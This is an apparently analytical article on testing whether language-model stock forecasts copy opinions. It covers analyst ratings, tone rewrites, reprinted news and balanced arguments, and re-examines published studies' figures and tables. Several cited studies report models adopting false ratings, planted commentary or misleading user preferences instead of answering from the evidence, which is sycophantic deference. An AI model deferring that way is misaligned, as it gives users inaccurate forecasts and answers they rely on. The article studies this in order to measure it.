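The false-rating score can overstate the share of answers that the model copied. Suppose an analyst rates a company bullish and the tester changes the rating to neutral. A model that finds the evidence mixed might answer "neutral" anyway, and the score would count this as copying.

We can put an upper limit on how often this happens. The false rating always differs from the true one, so a model can match it only if its answer also differs from the true rating. When GPT-5 saw no rating, its answer differed from the true one in 12.6% of cases. Even if all of those answers happened to match the false rating, they would explain only 12.6 of the 33.5 points. The false rating must account for at least the other 20.9.

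In general, if $A$ is the agreement with the true rating when it is removed and $F$ is the agreement with the false rating when it is shown, both in percent, then

$$\text{minimum influence} = F - (100 - A).$$

The real influence is probably larger. If Hu and Zhao chose the false rating at random from the two wrong ones, with equal chances, only about half of GPT-5's departures would match it by chance. Chance matches would then explain 6 points, and the false rating would explain the other 27.

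The 87.4% figure does not match GPT-5's scores for the nine sectors, which average 84.7% when weighted by the number of reports. The same calculation reproduces the published averages for Mistral-7B and gemma-7b. Using 84.7% instead lowers the minimum from 21 points to 18.

Mistral-7B departed from the true rating in 21.2% of cases when it had not seen that rating, but it matched the false rating in 60.4% of cases when shown it. The false rating therefore accounts for at least 39 percentage points of those matches, which is a large effect.

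The calculation shows no effect for gemma-7b. The model differed from the true rating in 12.4% of cases and matched the false one in 11.5%, so chance could explain every match. These results don't prove that gemma-7b ignores ratings, because its agreement with the true rating rose by 10 points when it was given that rating. It may use the rating to settle unclear cases but disregard it when the report contradicts it.

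The raw scores can also rank models in the wrong order. DeepSeek-V2-Lite matched the false rating more often than GPT-4 did, but it disagreed with the analysts on 43% of reports even without a rating, so many of its matches could be coincidences. The minimum influence is 13 points for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 38 for GPT-4. Hu and Zhao found no strong link between herding and model size, which is consistent with GPT-4 getting almost the same result as the much smaller Mistral-7B.

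Ordinary variation between runs doesn't undermine these minimums. If a model's erratic answer to a report without a rating differs from the analyst's, the calculation already counts it as a departure. Sampling error is also small, at about one percentage point for 8,868 reports.

The herding score can also miss some influence. Suppose a model is bullish on a company when the report contains no rating, but neutral when a false SELL rating is added. The rating has probably influenced the model, but the score doesn't count this because neutral doesn't match SELL. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* suggests that such partial moves are common. In its tests of seven models on 240 decisions in finance, health and other areas, switching between gain and loss wording changed the advice in 32.4% of cases, but reversed it between yes and no in only 0.6%. Nearly all the other changes were to or from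 "uncertain". A tester should therefore count every move towards the false opinion, or ask the model for a probability.

Following the false rating may be reasonable, since the model could not detect that someone had altered it. But the prompt asked for the model's own rating.

### Removing the rating does not remove the opinion

GPT-5 often agrees with the analysts even when their ratings are deleted from the reports. It may have reached the same conclusions from the facts, or it may have inferred their opinions from the remaining text. In the Oracle report, for example, the sentence after the deleted rating begins "We have a sense of relief", and a later one mentions "our biggest fears".

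*Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* shows how much of an analyst's opinion can survive this kind of edit. The researchers used a language model to score 41,640 reports on ten questions, such as whether the analyst expected profits to grow, then tested whether the scores could distinguish reports that raised the analyst's target price from those that cut it. The result was 0.860 for the original reports, where 0.5 is chance. It was 0.859 after the researchers masked the company's name, the target price and any mention of a change to it, so the remaining text revealed the direction of the change almost as well as the full report.

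A report with its rating removed is therefore a poor substitute for a report without opinions. The difference between the first two versions of the test shows the effect of stating the rating, which may be only part of the analyst's influence.

Deleting a whole sentence to remove an opinion can also remove other information. In Hu and Zhao's sample report on Bank of America, the first sentence contains the BUY rating, a target price of $30 and a mention of the first-quarter results. Changing BUY to SELL leaves the target price in place, but a model might detect that it conflicts with the new rating.

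A cleaner edit changes only the rating. For example, the Calder note could begin "We cover Calder Pumps (CLDR)". The tester could also run every report with each of the three possible ratings to see how far each one moves the forecast for the same company.

### Does copying make the forecasts worse?

Hu and Zhao also tested whether herding affects accuracy. They measured each stock's alpha over the 60 trading days after the report. Within each year, they labelled the top 30% bullish, the bottom 30% bearish and the middle 40% neutral.

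The analysts' ratings matched these labels 33.1% of the time. Given the ratings, most models scored between 32% and 34%. GPT-5 scored 33.0% with the rating and 33.6% without it.

A forecaster who ignored the reports and always answered "neutral" would have scored 40%. No model reached that in any version of the experiment, even when Hu and Zhao filtered out opinionated sentences or retrained models to resist opinions. The best result was 38.2%. Always answering "neutral" would be useless to an investor, but the comparison shows that accuracy here depends heavily on how often a forecaster chooses the most common label.

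It also shows how little information the analysts' ratings contained about this outcome. If someone had shuffled the same ratings (72.3% bullish, 27.4% neutral and 0.3% bearish) at random among the companies, the expected score would have been

$$0.723 \times 30\% + 0.274 \times 40\% + 0.003 \times 30\% \approx 32.7\%.$$

The analysts' actual 33.1% is 0.4 points higher, which could easily be chance. A model whose own forecasts are no better than chance would do hardly any worse by copying ratings like these. That may be why removing the ratings improved the four commercial models by less than one point each.

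Without the ratings, the accuracy of several open models fell to between 26% and 28%. Hu and Zhao interpret this as further evidence that the models rely on human opinions. If they are right, copying those opinions had made these models more accurate.

However, these low scores are hard to reconcile with the herding scores. Without the rating, gemma-7b scored 26.7%, which is 6.4 points below the analysts, but it agreed with them on 87.6% of reports. Where they agreed, they were right or wrong together, so the whole gap must come from the other 12.4%. The analysts would have to be right on at least half of those reports, although they were right on only a third overall. Always answering "bullish" would have scored 30%, more than gemma-7b did. The researchers may have made an error in scoring these models' answers.

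Measuring accuracy on the reports with false ratings would test more directly whether copying harms the forecasts, but the published accuracy results don't include those reports. The study therefore gives much stronger evidence that copying happens than that it makes forecasts less accurate.

It may also understate copying on new reports. The Oracle and Bank of America reports date from 2020, before the models' training cutoffs, so some models may have resisted a false rating partly because their training data included the outcome.

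Questions with known answers give clearer evidence of harm. *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions they can answer from company filings. The prompts also included invented user beliefs and preferences that conflicted with the correct answer.

| Model | Accuracy without added text | With neutral added text | With misleading user preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
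| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 83% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 83% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 83% | 24% |

The neutral text, included as a control, had little effect, so the length of the prompt can't explain the large drops. The effect also depended on how the opinion reached the model. When the user rejected GPT-5.2's answer and proposed a wrong one, its accuracy stayed at 87%. When GPT-5.2 received the misleading preferences from a software tool instead of in the prompt, it scored 79%.

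The questions were about facts rather than forecasts, and the researchers wrote the preferences to mislead. The results still show that a tester should vary where the opinion appears, because a model that resists an analyst's rating might follow the same view when the user states it.

### Changing the tone and keeping the numbers

A rating is easy to find and replace, but the tone of a report is spread across many words. To test its effect, the tester rewrites the wording and keeps every number, date and event. Here is a gloomy version of the Calder note, with the rating and the closing prediction removed:

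> We cover Calder Pumps (CLDR). In the quarter to 30 June 2023, revenue crept up by just 4% to $212 million, while net debt ballooned from $90 million to $140 million. Management has again shown worrying complacency. Orders for the coming quarter are down a painful 11% on a year earlier.

To make a cheerful version, the tester would keep the same figures but write that revenue "climbed" and that orders were "only" 11% lower. The tester then compares the forecasts for the two versions. It is safest to leave the sentence about management out of both, because "complacency" could be read as a claim about what managers did.

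*All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily such rewrites go wrong. To build a test of whether models can spot misleading financial news, the researchers used several methods, one of which was to ask GPT-4.1 to strengthen a paragraph's tone without changing its facts. They limited the length of the rewrites, used a separate program to check that positive texts had not become negative or the reverse, and had a financial expert review the results. A second expert still rejected 9 of the 47 tone rewrites in a sample, compared with 3 of 77 rewrites that changed a number.

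In one of their examples, the original sentence says that a policy may reduce a company's profit margins and lead to losses. The rewrite mentions a possible bankruptcy crisis, which is a new claim about the company's finances. If a forecast fell after that edit, the tester couldn't tell whether the tone or the new claim caused the fall. Someone who hasn't seen the forecasts should therefore list the facts in each version and check that the lists match.

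Asking the model whether a text is slanted cannot replace this test. When Jiang and colleagues showed models a single paragraph and asked whether it contained misinformation, the best result was 56.7%, little better than guessing. Models did much better when they could compare the paragraph with the original.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 has reliably shown whether current large models copy an opinion in the text when they forecast stocks from real company reports. The closest is *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts* (Khaybullina, 2026), in which six small open models read short, invented earnings announcements and predicted whether the stock would beat or lag the market the next day.

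She independently varied whether the stock had recently risen or fallen, whether profits had beaten or missed expectations, and whether a sentence of commentary was positive or negative. One pair was "I feel optimistic about this announcement" and "I feel pessimistic about this announcement". The prompt stated that the commentary was opinion and added no facts, so the models had no good reason to treat it as information, whereas the models in Hu and Zhao's test could reasonably have treated the rating that way.

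Khaybullina divided the probability of a positive answer by the combined probability of a positive or negative answer. The table shows the average change in this share, in percentage points, when the commentary went from negative to positive or when the result went from missing expectations to beating them.

| Model | Parameters | Effect of positive commentary | Effect of beating expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
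| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 4.0 | −0.2 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.1 billion | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 30.4 | −0.2 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 6.5 | −0.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | 45.0 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 billion | 9.8 | 86.8 |

In five of the six models, commentary that the prompt described as uninformative affected the forecast more than the news about profits did. In Phi-3.5-mini, its effect was almost seven times as large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the largest model, the profits had the larger effect, but the commentary still moved the forecast by about 10 points.

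The placebo, an irrelevant detail about an office, moved the forecasts of Phi-3.5-mini and Qwen2.5-7B by about 6 points on average, counting moves in either direction. By the same measure, the commentary moved Phi-3.5-mini's forecasts by 45 points and Qwen2.5-7B's by 11. The commentary's effect was therefore far larger than the placebo's for Phi-3.5-mini, but less than twice as large for Qwen2.5-7B. The placebo moved Qwen2.5-0.5B's forecasts more than the commentary did.

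The answer format also affected some forecasts. Khaybullina asked the models to answer A or B and then swapped the meanings of the letters. TinyLlama's forecast changed direction in 83% of cases, so it was mostly responding to the letters. Qwen2.5-7B's forecast changed in only 2%. The results also depend on the compressed model files she used. In a check on six selected cases, rebuilding one file changed a score by as much as 46 points.

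The experiment is well controlled for what it covers, but it leaves the main question open. The models are tiny by current standards, and the announcements are much shorter than an analyst's report. The experiment also adds one opinion to a fixed text rather than rewriting the text. Some of the added sentences express a view of the stock, such as "This announcement leaves me upbeat about the shares", so the measured effect reflects both tone and stated opinion.

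In *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs*, Matera (2025) used a language model to rewrite executives' prepared remarks from real earnings calls to be more optimistic, more uncertain or more confident, instructing it to keep the figures. He had the same model check the rewrites in a second run and discarded those that failed. He then fed the remaining rewrites into a separate statistical model trained to predict analysts' profit forecasts. The optimistic rewrites raised the predicted forecasts by an average of 0.35% of the share price.

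This is evidence about a model of analysts' behaviour, not about what a language model would forecast for the stock. A second version of Matera's statistical model adds to the evidence that tone can carry information. It was trained on companies' actual later profits, and it also gave higher predictions for the optimistic rewrites. Rewriting a speech can't raise a company's profits, and the tone a tester adds carries no information about them, so the higher predictions probably reflect a pattern in the original calls, in which executives sounded more optimistic when business was about to improve.

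*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* provides the best evidence that wording alone affects larger models, although it concerns general advice. Switching between gain and loss wording changed GPT-5's advice in 33% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6's in 23%. In a follow-up with three models, changing the wording changed the advice in 34% of comparisons, while repeating the same prompt did so in only 7%, a difference that random variation can't explain.

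Two studies of simulated trading suggest that a headline's effect depends on the setting. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) gave three models a holding of 300 shares and showed them bad-news headlines. The models sold in 77% to 100% of cases, whatever the wording, so they seem to have reacted to the event rather than to how the headline described it. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), trading agents sold 31.4% of the stocks they held after a bad headline and 31.2% when the headlines were hidden. Agents with more information to weigh may react less to any single headline.

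## Testing whether more coverage alone moves the forecast

A model that searches for news usually reads several articles, and some may repeat the same report. Suppose a news agency reports that orders at Calder Pumps fell 11%, and nine websites reprint the story. A model that finds all ten articles has one piece of evidence, but it may lower its forecast as if ten journalists had each discovered a problem.

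Reprints are common. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, ran a text-matching program on 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 and matched 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample omitted many of the matching articles and the program missed reworded stories. Of the 150 matched pairs the researchers labelled, 52 were news agency stories, 40 were stories shared between titles with the same owner, 22 were other licensed content and 8 were press releases. Most of the rest were false matches, caused by shared text such as login notices.

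### How much several reports should count

Many articles are only partly independent. Two journalists may interview different customers but rely on the same company statement. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built artificial questions for which they could calculate how much evidence such reports provide. Each report states whether a hidden fact is true, and is right 65% of the time. The correlation between the errors of reports from the same source, δ, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the reports are always right or wrong together.

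Suppose the fact starts with a 50% chance of being true. One report in favour raises this to 65%. If three reports from one source all support it, the correct probability is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (0.35/0.65)^{w}},$$

where $w$ is the number of independent reports that the three are worth.

| Correlation (δ) | Worth of three agreeing reports ($w$) | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.86 |
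| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

A model that counts three copies of a report as three independent reports would therefore answer 0.86 when the right answer is 0.65. With real news, nobody knows how correlated the articles are. Exact copies are the easiest test because we know the extra articles should not change the forecast.

### Running the test

The tester gives the model several sets of articles about Calder and asks each time for the probability that the stock will rise.

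| Version | What the model reads | What should happen to the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | One report that orders fell 11% | – |
| Copies | The same report three times, under three outlets' names | No change |
| One outlet | The same report three times, under one outlet's name | No change |
| Rewordings | Three versions of the report with identical facts | No change |
| Placebo | The report and two balanced articles that add no new facts | No change |
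| New evidence | The report and two others with new bad news, such as a cancelled contract | A fall |

The tester runs each version several times, shuffles the order of the articles and subtracts the placebo's effect from that of the copies. The last version is there to catch a model that reads only the first article, since such a model would pass all the other rows.

### Copies and rewordings

Metales and colleagues ran a similar test on four models. They wrote claims about invented people, such as where a person was born, so the models couldn't check them against memory. The table shows how often each model accepted 80 false claims as true.

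| Model | One report | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies, one outlet | Three differently worded reports | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 0% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14 billion) | 21% | 90% | 62% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 61% | 100% | 0% |

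The evidence of double counting is the change in acceptance rates from one column to the next. Accepting a false claim wasn't a mistake in itself. The models had only the reports to go on, and they accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates.

That change is very large for the two small models. Llama 3.2 seems to have responded to the number of outlets, since three copies from one outlet had no effect, while phi4 responded to both the number of outlets and the repetition. The increases for the Gemini models were small enough to be due to chance, and Flash had little room to rise because it already accepted 93% of the claims after one report.

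Gemini 2.5 Pro was much less affected by exact copies, but it accepted every claim when three reports made it in different words. This may be reasonable, because different wording is a weak sign of independent reporting. But a tester who tries only exact copies could miss the problem. When a note described the three reports as rewrites of one story, the model accepted only 36% of the claims.

After reading a note that the three copies shared a source, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims, true or false. If it had simply counted the copies as one report, it would have accepted about 64% of the claims, as it did with a single report. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the story.

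Acceptance did not keep rising with the number of copies. With ten, it fell to 44% for Llama 3.2 and 50% for phi4, so a tester should try several numbers. Irrelevant text can also raise acceptance more than extra copies do. When Metales and colleagues mixed the three copies with seven reports about other claims, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rose from 76% to 99%, a bigger increase than from adding two copies to a single report. Without a placebo, a tester could easily mistake this increase for an effect of coverage.

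*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) compared rewordings of a single document with documents that made separate arguments. Four models answered contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and then received up to ten documents that opposed each initial answer. The rewordings reversed 70% to 77% of the answers, while the distinct documents reversed 63% to 68%.

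Naphade concludes that the models confuse repetition with consensus, but length may account for part of the difference if the sets of rewordings were longer than the sets of distinct documents. The collection averaged fewer than five documents on each side of a question, and a language model can produce as many rewordings as a tester wants. Distinct documents were more effective when the model saw only one or two.

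Reworded copies of a document had less influence when the model had already read one document on each side, though this was consistent only for Llama-3.1-70B, the largest open model in the comparison. Models were also more likely to keep their initial answer when the document supporting it came first, so the tester should shuffle the articles.

### Does the named source matter?

A careful reader would give more weight to a company filing than to an anonymous post. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether 13 open models also weigh information by its source. They showed each model two tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or organisation, and named a source for each. The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users.

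When the researchers showed a social media user's table twice, the models reversed that preference and favoured the user's table over the government's. The second copy moved the probabilities by about 30 percentage points on average, even though it came from the same user. Attributing the two copies to different users moved the probabilities by 34 points. Naming both users above a single table, which adds a supporter without repeating the text, moved them by only 6.

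Repeated text influenced these models more than the number of people behind it. Llama 3.2 showed the opposite pattern in the experiment by Metales and colleagues. Because models can differ in this way, a tester needs to vary the outlets and the repetition separately. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but in most cases did not fully restore their original preferences.

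Lu and Zhang found that the publisher had no effect on the forecast. They added five fabricated articles that pointed towards "yes" and varied only the name of the outlet. The average forecast rose by 0.215 when the articles carried the names of major news agencies, by 0.212 with obscure websites and by 0.214 with the outlets that appeared most often in the collection.

These results may not conflict. Schuster and colleagues made the source almost the only difference between two equally plausible answers. Lu and Zhang's system condenses each article into bullet points before it forecasts, so the publisher's name may never have reached the final step. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* gives some support to the finding of no effect, because labelling reports as coming from Reuters, AP and BBC News did not make any of the four models accept more claims. But *Evidence Integration in Large Language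 Models* (2026) reports that a claimed source changes how much weight models give evidence, even when nothing in the text confirms the claim.

Before testing source names on the Calder articles, the tester should therefore check that the names appear in the text the model reads when it makes its forecast. If they do, the tester can swap them between articles without changing the rest of the wording.

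### More articles on real forecasting questions

Tests with copies isolate the effect of repetition, but ordinary search results mix repetition with new facts. In Lu and Zhang's set of 500 questions, the average forecast was 0.20 when the system used no documents and 0.46 when it used three to five, although only 15% of the events happened.

Lu and Zhang did not assign the number of documents at random, so the comparison may partly reflect the questions. An event that is about to happen may attract more coverage. It is fairer to compare forecasts for the same 500 questions with the search turned on and off:

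| Forecasting model | Average forecast without search | Average forecast with search | Brier score without search | Brier score with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.159 | 0.250 |
| Hermes-3-8B | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.192 | 0.226 |

Searching made both models less accurate. Both became slightly better at giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to those that didn't, so the articles contained some useful information. But the models also raised their forecasts overall, which reduced accuracy more than the information improved it.

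The balanced articles in the placebo also raised the average forecast, by 0.036 for Qwen and 0.029 for Hermes. When a prompt told Qwen to give more weight to base rates, the articles raised its average forecast by 0.070. A consistent rise of 0.036 is meaningful even though it is smaller than Qwen's noise floor of 0.06, because the noise floor counts changes in either direction, and most of those cancel out in an average over 500 questions. In a single forecast, a rise of that size would be impossible to detect.

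A model's general tendency to answer "yes" could look like optimism about the company. The tester can check for this by asking in one conversation whether Calder's shares will rise and in another whether they will fall. If extra articles raise the probability the model gives in both cases, it is responding to the amount of coverage.

The forecasters in this experiment were small, and the questions were about general events. Karkar and Chopra (2026) tested larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*. They took about 10,000 prediction-market questions from between January and July 2025, after the models' training cutoffs. They removed the trivial and personal ones and sampled 150, with 25 in each of six categories. Four models answered each question twice, once without news and once with up to ten news snippets published before the question appeared.

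This table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over the four models.

| Category | Without news | With news | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% | +12 |
| Sports | 52% | 59% | +7 |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | +1 |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | −5 |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | −10 |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | −14 |

Accuracy across all six categories hardly changed, falling from 64% to 62%. The changes within individual categories are suggestive, but the evidence is weak. The 12-point gain in finance amounts to three questions out of 25, and without a placebo, the effect of the news content can't be separated from the effect of a longer prompt.

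The published Brier scores are even less reliable. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly without news, but its Brier score was 0.40. If its probabilities had matched its answers, the score would have been at most $0.88 \times 0.25 + 0.12 \times 1 = 0.34$. Either the probabilities didn't match the answers or the researchers scored them incorrectly.

Karkar and Chopra also read the models' explanations and named three ways in which news led to wrong answers:

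- **Recency bias** is giving recent headlines too much weight compared with longer-term patterns.
- **Rumour overweighting** is treating speculation as if it were confirmed.
- **Definition drift** is changing the meaning of the question to fit the search results. In one case, a question about applications to a programme called MATS became a question about the Mid-America Trucking Show.

Their example of recency bias is a forecast about the S&P 500. On 11 June 2025, they asked whether the index would be above 6,050 two days later. Without news, the model gave a probability of 0.34. It then read that the index had returned to 6,000 and that strategists had raised their year-end targets, with one going to 6,050. Its forecast rose to 0.54, but the index finished below 6,050.

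One wrong forecast doesn't prove a bias, and part of the increase was justified. The model's first answer listed the current level of the index as unknown, and the news included it. But a probability of 0.54 was still too high, because the index needed to rise by about 0.8% in two days. If daily changes have a standard deviation of 1%, a rise that large happens a little under 30% of the time. The year-end targets were opinions about a date six months away, so they were of little use for a two-day forecast.

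A stock forecaster also has to handle news that arrives over weeks. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) collected 1,613 pairs, each made up of a question from Metaculus, a site where people publish and revise forecasts, and a related news item. They compared each change in a model's confidence with the change in the human forecasters' combined prediction over the same period.

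The researchers conclude that models often move in the right direction but not far enough, though their figures for direction are less encouraging. Given the latest news item, their best model, with 7 billion parameters, matched the human direction (up, down or unchanged) 35% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models did better when the researchers asked only for the direction, without probabilities, and the 8-billion-parameter model then reached 49%.

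More news made the two larger models worse. When they received every item so far instead of just the latest, their agreement with the human forecasters fell from 35% to 32% and from 34% to 30%. The 8-billion-parameter model's figure fell from 49% to 44%. The 7-billion-parameter model also answered "up" in 278 cases where the human forecast had not moved, compared with 221 when it received only the latest item. This resembles the upward drift in Lu and Zhang's forecasts.

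The comparison is limited because the researchers selected the news by its similarity to forecasters' comments, and the forecasters may have reacted to something else. The older items could also contain additional facts, so the experiment measures how models handle a longer history, not the effect of repetition alone.

### Larger models need their own test

Results from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters don't show how the best current models treat repeated news. Shao and colleagues gave their artificial questions to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and to the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Each prompt contained six reports from two sources and stated how reliable and how correlated the reports were.

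When the errors were independent, Opus and Sol gave almost exactly the correct probabilities, but this alone doesn't show that they avoid double counting, because counting every report is correct in that case. A more relevant test, which the researchers had registered in advance, found that the four models, on average, did take the correlation into account when weighing the reports. Haiku still gave too much weight to agreeing reports from one source when the correlation was 1.

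The researchers also tried to fix this by telling the models to count only the earliest report from each source. Opus and Sol followed the instruction in all 744 questions with independent errors, and their answers got worse because they discarded useful reports. Their average squared distance from the correct probability rose by 0.044. For Haiku, the instruction increased this error measure by 0.030 when the reports were independent and reduced it by 0.030 when the correlation was 1. Anyone who adds such an instruction to a stock prompt, merges duplicate stories or forecasts from one document at a time should therefore test the method with new evidence as well as with copies.

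These prompts stated the correlation between reports, but ten news articles about Calder would not, and some might not name the agency that wrote the original. A model that weighs reports correctly when it is told how they are related could still fail to notice that all ten articles came from the same source.

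## Testing whether the forecast responds to the evidence

Independent analysis requires a model to respond to the facts as well as resist framing and repetition. A model that always answers "neutral" resists both but ignores the facts. To check whether a forecast responds to the facts, the tester changes them and keeps the framing the same. Li and colleagues did this by turning Nvidia's good quarterly results into bad ones and leaving its share prices unchanged.

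### Tilting the evidence by known amounts

One changed fact may be too weak to justify a new rating, so a tester learns more by starting with facts that balance and then adding to one side, a step at a time. For Calder, the procedure is:

1. Write a version with no opinions, two good facts and two bad ones.
2. Write further versions that add one, two, three and four bad facts, and do the same with good facts.
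3. Run each version at least ten times, shuffling the facts each time.
4. Plot the share of "sell" answers against the number of extra bad facts.

Good and bad news are hard to balance evenly, because nobody knows whether a fall in orders matters as much as a fall in debt. It helps to test the model on two opposite versions of the facts. In one, orders rise 11% and debt rises by $50 million, and in the other, both fall by the same amounts. If the model gives more weight to orders, it will lean towards "buy" in the first version and "sell" in the second, and these will roughly cancel in the average. Any lean that remains comes from the model rather than the facts.

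The resulting curve shows the model's lean when the facts balance, and how much each further fact counts. A simple formula separates the two:

$$\ln\frac{P_{\text{sell}}}{P_{\text{buy}}} = a + b\,x,$$

where $x$ is the number of extra bad facts, $a$ is the lean and $b$ is the weight of each fact. The model reaches even odds when $x = -a/b$. Here are three invented models, with the share of "sell" answers each would give:

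| Model | Balanced | 1 extra bad fact | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lean, responsive ($a=0$, $b=1.1$) | 50% | 75% | 90% | 96% | 99% |
| Leans to "buy", responsive ($a=-2.2$, $b=1.1$) | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Leans to "buy", barely responsive ($a=-2.2$, $b=0.2$) | 10% | 12% | 14% | 17% | 20% |

The last two look identical when the good and bad facts balance. A tester who added only one bad fact might not tell them apart, but adding four makes the difference obvious.

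### Four kinds of forecaster

The framing and evidence tests together sort models into four groups. The examples are from Khaybullina's experiment with invented earnings announcements. The first figure is the effect of positive commentary and the second is the effect of beating profit expectations, both in percentage points.

| | Evidence moves the forecast | Evidence does not move the forecast |
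|---|---|---|
| **Framing does not move the forecast** | Independent analysis. None of the six models | A fixed answer, from memory, a standing lean or a habit of format. TinyLlama (0.2 and −0.1) |
| **Framing moves the forecast** | A mixture of analysis and repetition. Qwen2.5-7B (9.8 and 86.8) | Repetition of the story. Qwen2.5-1.5B (30.4 and −0.2) |

TinyLlama shows why the second test matters. Commentary affected it less than it affected any other model, so it would have ranked first on a framing test alone, but the news about profits hardly affected it either. Many published results cover only one of the two tests. In *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), for example, changing the framing reversed 20.4% of investment decisions across 11 models, and changing the analyst's credentials reversed 22.6%. Those figures place the models in the bottom row of the table, but they don't measure the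 response to evidence, which determines the column.

A model in the right-hand column may have failed to understand the fact, or understood it and not used it. Khaybullina checked this by asking separately whether profits had beaten or missed expectations. The question requires a comparison, because a company can lose money and still beat expectations if a larger loss was expected. When the models answered in words, the four smallest were right between 51% and 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so we can't conclude that they understood the news and ignored it. Phi-3.5-mini was right 84% of the time, yet its forecast still depended far more on the commentary than on the news. A tester should add a comprehension question like this whenever changing a fact doesn't affect the forecast.

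### Balanced arguments about 427 companies

Even a model that interprets the facts correctly may give more weight to those that fit a view it already has, which is called confirmation bias. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, tested six models for it. They chose 427 companies that had stayed in the S&P 500 for five years, so that the models' training data would cover them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not one of the six, invented four arguments for buying each stock and four for selling it. Some arguments used financial figures and others described events. Each included a predicted share price move of exactly 5%, so that the two sides would be equal.

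In the balanced test, the models received equal numbers of arguments from each side, in random order, and had to choose between buy and sell. The researchers repeated this ten times for each stock and calculated a preference score:

$$\pi = \left|\frac{N_{\text{buy}} - N_{\text{sell}}}{10}\right|.$$

In one example, a model received two arguments for a 5% rise in the share price of the oil producer Diamondback Energy and two for a 5% fall. Its answer was to buy because "the net effect is positive", although the net effect was zero.

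A model with no preference would not score 0, because ten coin tosses seldom split exactly five and five. The average score for random answers is

$$\binom{10}{5}\Big/2^{10} = \frac{252}{1024} \approx 0.25.$$

The table gives the range of scores across 11 industry sectors, the scores for the largest and smallest quarters of the companies, and the result of a further test described below.

| Model | Sectors, lowest to highest | Largest companies | Smallest companies | Lead of contrarian arguments (points) |
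|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.75–0.96 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.63–0.84 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 25 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.41–0.65 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.33–0.54 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34–0.48 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 40 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.32–0.47 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 31 |

Llama 4 and DeepSeek nearly always gave the same answer about a given stock. GPT-4.1 and Mistral were much closer to chance than their scores make them appear. Both scored about 0.42, which is what a model would score if it chose the same side seven times in ten for every stock.

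Most of the models Lee and colleagues tested answer more consistently about large companies. The paper concludes that these models prefer large companies, but its formula discards whether a model chose to buy or sell, so a model that always sold large companies' shares would score as high as one that always bought them. For the sector results, the researchers tested the gap between each model's highest- and lowest-scoring sectors. Eleven sectors make 55 possible pairs, so the largest gap will often look significant by chance, and a weaker result such as Gemini's (p = 0.035) may mean nothing.

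The further test compared momentum arguments, which hold that a recent price trend will continue, with contrarian arguments, which hold that it will reverse. All six models sided with the contrarian argument more often, and the lead was statistically significant for four of them. However, Llama 4's lead of 29 points was highly significant while Mistral's lead of 31 points was far from significant, which is hard to explain if the two figures cover similar numbers of decisions.

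### How much counter-evidence it takes

A preference score can't show how much opposing evidence it takes to change a model's answer. A model that breaks every tie with "buy" would score 1, even if it switched to "sell" as soon as there were more arguments for selling than for buying. Lee and colleagues therefore took the stocks in each model's highest-scoring group and strengthened the arguments against the model's preferred answer.

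When the prompt contained only opposing arguments, every model reversed its decision almost every time. Models reversed far less often once the prompt included any support for their original preference, even though the opposing arguments always outnumbered the supporting ones. The rate fell most for Llama 4 and DeepSeek, the models with the highest preference scores. A second version used equal numbers of supporting and opposing arguments, but the opposing ones predicted bigger price changes. When the supporting arguments predicted a 5% change and the opposing ones predicted 15%, most models still reversed less than 60% of the time.

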